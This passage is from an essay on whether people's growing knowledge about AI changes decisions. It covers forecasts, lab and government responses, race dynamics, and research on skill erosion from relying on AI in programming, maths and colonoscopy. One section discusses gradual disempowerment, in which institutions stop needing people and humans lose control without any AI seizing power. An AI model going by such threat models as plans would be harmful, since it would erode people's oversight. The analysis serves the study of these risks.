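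Patel had unusual advantages, including access to leading researchers and help from three people on the essay. The same kind of evidence doesn't persuade everyone. After a week among San Francisco's researchers, Lambert (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026) agreed that AI would soon be superhuman at the engineering side of their work. But Lambert thinks this will make experiments easier without making the models dramatically different.

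*Quickly, There's No Time* argues that people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing the same acceleration. But people had a reason to wait, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and stood to gain from sounding as if their products were improving quickly. People who wait for independent confirmation will make fewer mistakes, but in this case waiting delayed their new forecasts by about two months.

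People may not need to agree on the odds before they agree on what to do. Some sceptics in the 2023 project said that a 1% risk and a 25% risk called for the same policy, since both were far too high. Ege Erdil put the odds of superhuman AI before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put them at over 50%, but they agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that either figure was high enough to need a serious plan.

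### Whose learning counts

In an essay that drew 82 million views in early 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer wrote that "a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies" were shaping the future, and that even most people in the AI industry had almost no influence (reprinted in Twyman, *Something Big Is Happening For Sure*, 2026). Shumer is right that these people can act unusually fast on what they learn. OpenAI, for example, needed no vote or treaty to restrict its Astra model. When it found that the model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, it decided to limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

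A researcher who disagrees with the company's leaders has less power. Anthropic could replace Coxon, and the resignation had a larger effect through what outsiders learned from it. In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). By mid-November both companies had released stronger models.

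But leaving also means that Robinson can no longer help decide what OpenAI tells the public about its models' dangers, and somebody less worried may now do that work. Hubinger publicly endorsed Coxon's warning while remaining an employee. This is hard to do often and requires a tolerant employer, but it suggests that an informed employee can sometimes have influence both inside and outside the company.

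Voters can together stop a company from building something, though a single voter rarely changes a decision. In November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). To vote on a data centre, a resident mainly has to understand its effects on electricity bills, water and air, which is much quicker to learn than how to test a model. But these votes give residents more control over where companies build than over what they do with the computers.

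Legislators have formal power but often don't know how to use it. One interrupted García Martínez during a briefing to object, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do". Specialists such as the contracts lawyer therefore have more influence than their numbers suggest. The House audit bill would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors of AI models, and someone would have to specify what those auditors must check. With a lead time of three years, the lawyer would be too late to shape a law that Congress passed in 2027, but might be in time to help enforce or amend it.

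### Competition, money and rivalry

A defender of the influence claim can explain most of these events without mentioning what anyone understood. HAWK's designers gave up something nobody used. The government and the companies sped up a switch they already intended to make and few people had a strong reason to oppose. But when British legislators asked for a ban that might have driven away an industry, their government refused, even though dozens of legislators had changed their minds. On this reading, people act on new knowledge when they have little to lose by it, and otherwise do what their interests already favoured.

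Companies also have far better access to the people who decide. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters in the 15 months to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. The comparison with ControlAI is somewhat unfair, because ControlAI concentrated on ordinary MPs and peers, and ministers have good reasons to meet the companies they might regulate. In the United States, four technology companies employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count that García Martínez quotes. Investors and companies prepared to spend up to $200 million on the midterms. But Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in those elections and that groups favouring AI safety did well.

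Competition can hold back even the people at the top. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). A little algebra shows why three rivals might all believe this and still keep going. Suppose a company's leaders think that the race has a probability r of ending in a disaster that would cost them L. If they slow down alone, they remove a share s of that risk and lose C in sales and position. They should slow down if

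s × r × L > C

If the other companies would carry on regardless, s might be only 0.05. Leaders who learn enough to raise their estimate of r from 10% to 40% would have four times as much reason to slow down, while an agreement that bound every rival would raise s to 1 and give them 20 times as much. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why, once people take the danger seriously, learning how to make and enforce an agreement may be more useful than learning further reasons to worry.

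Slowing down has its own dangers. Paul Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can, and wants them to pause work on more capable models. But *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* also reports his fear that if a company built a very powerful model and held it back, someone would steal it. Better security would make theft less likely, so what a company's security engineers know could affect whether its leaders can safely hold a model back.

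What people learn about AI can also make them race harder. In March 2025 Anthropic told the Trump administration that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reports that it asked the government to develop the ability to test such systems quickly and to tighten controls on exports of AI chips. OpenAI warned that America's lead over China was "not wide and is narrowing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*. An official who believed both companies would have had equally good reasons to test AI models and to build them faster. In the formula, learning that AI will be very powerful raises L, but it also raises C because being first becomes more valuable. Learning that nobody can yet reliably control AI raises only r.

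The influence claim is wrong about any officials who race because of what they have learned, just as it was wrong about governments that drew dangerous lessons from nuclear weapons. It is right only about officials who would have raced anyway, and Trump may be one. He has said he favours kill switches for AI, but also that burdensome rules could make the country lose its lead, a worry many governments have had about other technologies. The Jakarta Post's article argues that governments accept higher economic costs once they see AI safety as a national security issue. That change also gives more say to defence officials, whose job includes staying ahead of rivals.

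The talks between the United States and China are the hardest case to judge. On 9 September Senator Chris Van Hollen called for an urgent dialogue on AI safety, but the two governments had already planned to meet later that month. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the US afterwards announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). No public record shows what either leader had learned about AI beforehand, or from whom, so outsiders cannot tell whether briefings, the summer's hacks or ordinary diplomacy produced the agreement.

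The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither side put this in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Before such a promise can restrain anyone, negotiators will have to agree on which decisions it covers and how each country can check that the other is keeping it. They will also need to understand the systems well enough to notice a loophole.

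## How relying on AI erodes the skills people would need

Negotiators who let AI read every draft for them may eventually be unable to spot a loophole themselves. The belief that learning is pointless could become self-fulfilling in this way. People who hold it stop practising and give more of their work to AI. After a few years they can't do the work alone or tell when AI has done it badly, so nobody has much reason to consult them. What they know then has no effect on decisions, even if it did when they stopped practising.

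Skill erosion is the loss of unaided skill, or the failure to develop it, because AI does the work. It can strengthen all three claims. The replacement claim depends on how AI compares with the learner, so it can become true because AI gets better or because people get worse. Relearning a lost skill adds to a person's lead time, which supports the timing claim. The influence claim also becomes stronger, because a briefing won't change the votes of officials who can no longer follow it.

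The belief that learning is pointless is self-fulfilling only where practice would have kept people useful. If AI is about to surpass every expert in a field anyway, people who stop learning it have predicted correctly. One lawyer who gives up also has little effect on the outcome unless many others do the same.

### How dependence could spread

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models how people might follow one another into dependence. Lambiotte, a mathematician at Oxford, imagines a large group of people who all do the same kind of task, either alone or with AI. Each has an unaided skill s between 0 and 1. Their work is worth

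s without AI, or b with AI

where b is higher if AI is better or cheaper. Skill grows with practice and decays without it:

ds/dt = λ(1 − s) without AI

ds/dt = −λs with AI

From time to time, each person looks at somebody else at random. If the other person works differently, they copy that person's method with probability

½ + ½β × (value of the other's work − value of their own)

Lambiotte sets β at 0.8. For example, people might reconsider about once a week, and their skills might take about five weeks to adjust (λ = 0.2).

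Suppose an expert's work is worth 1 and AI-assisted work is worth 0.6. An expert then copies an AI user with probability 0.34, and an AI user copies an expert with probability 0.66, so AI loses users where most people are experts. But an AI user who copies an expert doesn't acquire the expert's skill. Someone who has relied on AI for a long time has to start again with almost no skill, and after a week without AI their work is worth only 0.18. If they then compare their work with an AI user's, they go back to AI with probability 0.67. They would have to practise for about four and a half weeks to do as well as they did with AI, and in a group where nearly everyone uses it, only about 6% last that long.

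Let x be the share of people using AI and m the average skill of those working without it. With time in weeks,

dx/dt = βx(1 − x)(b − m)

so AI use grows when b is greater than m and shrinks when it is smaller. In a group of experts m is 1, and AI worth 0.6 dies out. In a group of AI users, the few people working alone have mostly just quit AI and are still bad at the task, so m is well below 0.6 and they drift back. The same AI can therefore leave the group in either of two stable states, with everyone skilled or everyone dependent. With these settings, experts switch to AI only if b is above 1, and dependent people give it up only if b falls below 0.32. If skills never decayed, both changes would happen at 1.

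A temporary price cut can move the group from one state to the other. For this part of the model, Lambiotte has people choose a method at random 2% of the time, because experts who never met an AI user would have nobody to copy. At first b is 0.6 and few people use AI. A price war then raises b to 1.2 for some weeks, after which it returns to 0.6. Lambiotte ran 20 simulations of 10,000 people for each length of price war and checked the result 400 weeks later:

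| Length of the price war | Simulations in which most people still relied on AI |
|---|---|
| 15 weeks | None |
| 16 weeks | 30% |
| 17 weeks or more | All |

After a long price war, most people do work worth 0.6, although nearly all of them did work worth about 1 before it. Anyone who quits AI does even worse for the first month, and few people stay off it that long.

If people forget half as fast, the price war has to last about 21 weeks instead of 16 to leave them stuck relying on AI, but they are no more likely to stop relying on it afterwards. If they relearn twice as fast, a dependent group in the model without random choices gives up AI once b falls below 0.49 instead of 0.32. Retraining people who want to work unaided could therefore help them stop relying on AI.

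A group's chances of returning to unaided work also depend on who has the skill. Lambiotte compared groups in which 70% of people used AI and average skill was 0.6. Some groups returned to unaided work, and others became wholly dependent on AI. A given amount of skill raised a group's chances of returning about three times as much if it belonged to people still working without AI than if it belonged to AI users.

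Lambiotte didn't fit the model to data, and real expertise takes much longer than five weeks to build. The people in the model also never plan ahead. Anyone who knew the equations would practise for five weeks and end up better off, and a profession or employer can plan that way. The most important assumption is that b falls back to 0.6. AI has been getting better and cheaper, and if b stays above 1, people in the model depend on AI and do more valuable work as a result. They are worse off only if they have lost something that the value of their work doesn't measure, such as the ability to judge AI or refuse its help.

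### Keeping enough practice

A month earlier, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, had described a closely related model. In theirs, AI users can keep some of their skill, and AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. If expert work is worth 1, there can be two stable states only if

(1 − η) / (1 + ρ) − c > 8m

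Here η is the skill that long-term AI users retain, c is the value lost through similarity, and m is how often people switch at random. The ratio ρ is large if people keep to one method long enough for their skill to adjust to it. For c = 0.25, m = 0.002 and ρ = 1, the second stable state disappears once long-term AI users retain about 47% of full skill. Without that second state, a temporary price cut would have only temporary effects. In Lambiotte's model, long-term users retain no skill.

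When ρ is high, people keep to one method for a long time. This makes it easier for the group to recover, but it also divides people into experts and those who can do almost nothing unaided.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a single learner who delegates more tasks whenever AI does them better. The learner ends up either fully skilled or fully dependent on AI. With the model's default settings, if the learner and the AI both start at a skill of 0.5, the learner becomes fully skilled by initially delegating less than a third of their tasks, and dependent by delegating more. If both start at 0.8, the threshold is one-ninth of tasks.

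Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts worse than the AI will eventually perform worse than if they had never used it, even if it helps at first. The proof assumes that a person who practises alone eventually approaches perfection and so overtakes the AI. This assumption may be realistic for a student using a mediocre model, but not for a mathematician using the best models of late 2026.

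### Testing people without AI

Experiments support the model's assumption that people learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

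The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise an AI programmer. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them this skill.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the most careful one, people did 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5 and then, with no warning, had to do three more without it. Those who had had access to GPT-5 solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for the rest. In a similar trial of reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%, and the AI group skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for the others.

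These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short a time for people to forget how to do fractions. The AI group had missed some practice and had perhaps become less willing to make an effort. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to persevere. The trials don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months of use.

Neither experiment tested whether people stop learning because they think it is pointless. The closest evidence is the skipped questions, which suggest that a few minutes with AI can make unaided work seem less worth the effort.

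*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except for those who also took part in elite contests that ban AI. Those contests may give people a reason to practise properly, or they may admit only people who already do. Even a dataset this large can't show how AI affects skills generally. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that AI companies' records show people using the skills they already have, but not whether they are developing new ones.

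### Doctors who stopped using AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A Polish team led by Krzysztof Budzyń compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

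The result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, who suspected that relying too much on AI partly explained it (Rogelberg, 2025, *Fortune*). But the study only compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Sánchez treats the result as a reason to investigate further.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

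| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one, but they don't rule it out. The Norwegian measure leaves out most growths of 5 mm or less, and in an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, AI helped doctors find many more adenomas of that size. If doctors had lost the habit of looking for the smallest growths, this trial would probably have missed it.

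### Help that preserves or raises skill

How people use AI seems to matter at least as much as whether they use it. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and sorted the AI users into six groups. The groups that let AI write or repair most of their code averaged 24% to 39% on the quiz. The groups that asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% to 86%, about as well as people without AI or better. The two highest scorers let AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code.

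Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their main fractions trial:

| Use of AI | Final problems solved |
|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 76% |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 89% |
| Never had AI | 77% |

In both studies people chose how to use AI, so the better learners may have been more interested or more able to begin with. Frigerio and colleagues cite an experiment that partly avoids this problem. People learned when AI gave them an explanation and left the decision to them. When it recommended an answer, they made better decisions at the time but didn't learn. Liu and colleagues note that in schools, an AI tutor that guided students instead of just giving answers did less harm to their later unaided work than ordinary GPT-4 did.

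AI may even help beginners learn what to look for. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own than those who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so individual differences between them could easily explain the result.

People don't always choose the kind of help that teaches them most. In Liu and colleagues' trial, 61% of those with AI mainly asked it for answers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles and found that they asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once they no longer had it. Cheap AI could therefore erode skills even if it can teach very well.

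### Institutions that stop needing people

People could lose influence even if they kept all their skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work, those institutions have less reason to consider what people want.

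People could lose control without any AI seizing power. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions AI makes faster and more cheaply may lose business to a competitor that lets AI decide. The competitor can then use its profits to lobby for laws that suit it, and governments that get most of their revenue from AI companies have less need of their citizens' consent. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could end up permanently unable to change course, even if every AI does what its owner asks.

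Today, a lawyer can stop a company from using an illegal contract by refusing to draft it. If AI drafts every contract, the lawyer loses that power, even if they can still recognise illegal clauses. Skill erosion would make this worse, because the lawyer might also stop recognising them.

The trials by Liu and colleagues suggest how people might become less capable. The researchers present them as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but fifteen minutes of work on fractions can't show whether governments will stop needing their citizens.

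AI that does what people want could warn them that they were losing influence and help them keep it. But a company that took such advice might still lose to a rival that ignored it, and people would have to understand the warning while they could still act on it.

Another reply is that people can have power without being useful. Pensioners have retired, but they vote, own property and often get their way, which is a good reason to doubt that influence disappears as soon as work does. But pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves, and people still staff the courts and police forces that protect their rights. Nobody knows how secure those rights would be if AI did nearly all of that work too.

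Slow adoption would give people time to respond, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about AI generally. Workers and citizens would do best to act early, because lasting protections are easiest to bargain for while institutions still need workers and citizens. To bargain for those protections, people have to understand what they are about to lose.

### Why mental arithmetic is a special case

Most people who own a calculator have become slower at arithmetic and are no worse off. A calculator is almost always right, anyone can check it with another one, and hardly anyone has to manage without one for long. If AI becomes as dependable, losing the skills it replaces might do just as little harm.

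This objection is stronger than it may seem, even in medicine. Suppose doctors use AI in a share a of colonoscopies. It raises their detection rate by G when it is on, but relying on it lowers their unaided rate by L. Overall they find adenomas in more patients if

a × G > (1 − a) × L

In one trial that Sánchez cites, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain (G) of 14.4 points. If the 6-point drop in Poland was entirely due to AI, patients would still benefit overall as long as doctors used AI in more than about 29% of procedures. But these figures come from different hospitals, and experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with AI, so they would gain nothing to offset any loss of skill. Where AI clearly helps and is nearly always available, though, banning it to protect unaided skill would be a mistake.

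The objection doesn't apply to the skill of noticing when AI is wrong. Sánchez describes studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when AI made a wrong suggestion, and even doctors trained to use AI followed bad advice. A second AI can catch some errors, but when the two disagree, someone still has to judge between them.

It also doesn't cover skills that people need in order to learn others. Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions, which students need before they can learn algebra. An accountant who already understands percentages can safely let a machine do the sums. But the contracts lawyer is still learning how AI tests work, and someone who has never worked through a test result may not know what to ask about one. People also need practice to develop what Matuschak calls taste.

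Finally, people need some skills because a tool may fail or an opponent may disable it. The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in about 2006, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It resumed the lessons about a decade later, partly because it feared an enemy could attack the satellite system. Many serving officers had learned the method before the lessons stopped, so the Navy didn't have to rediscover it.
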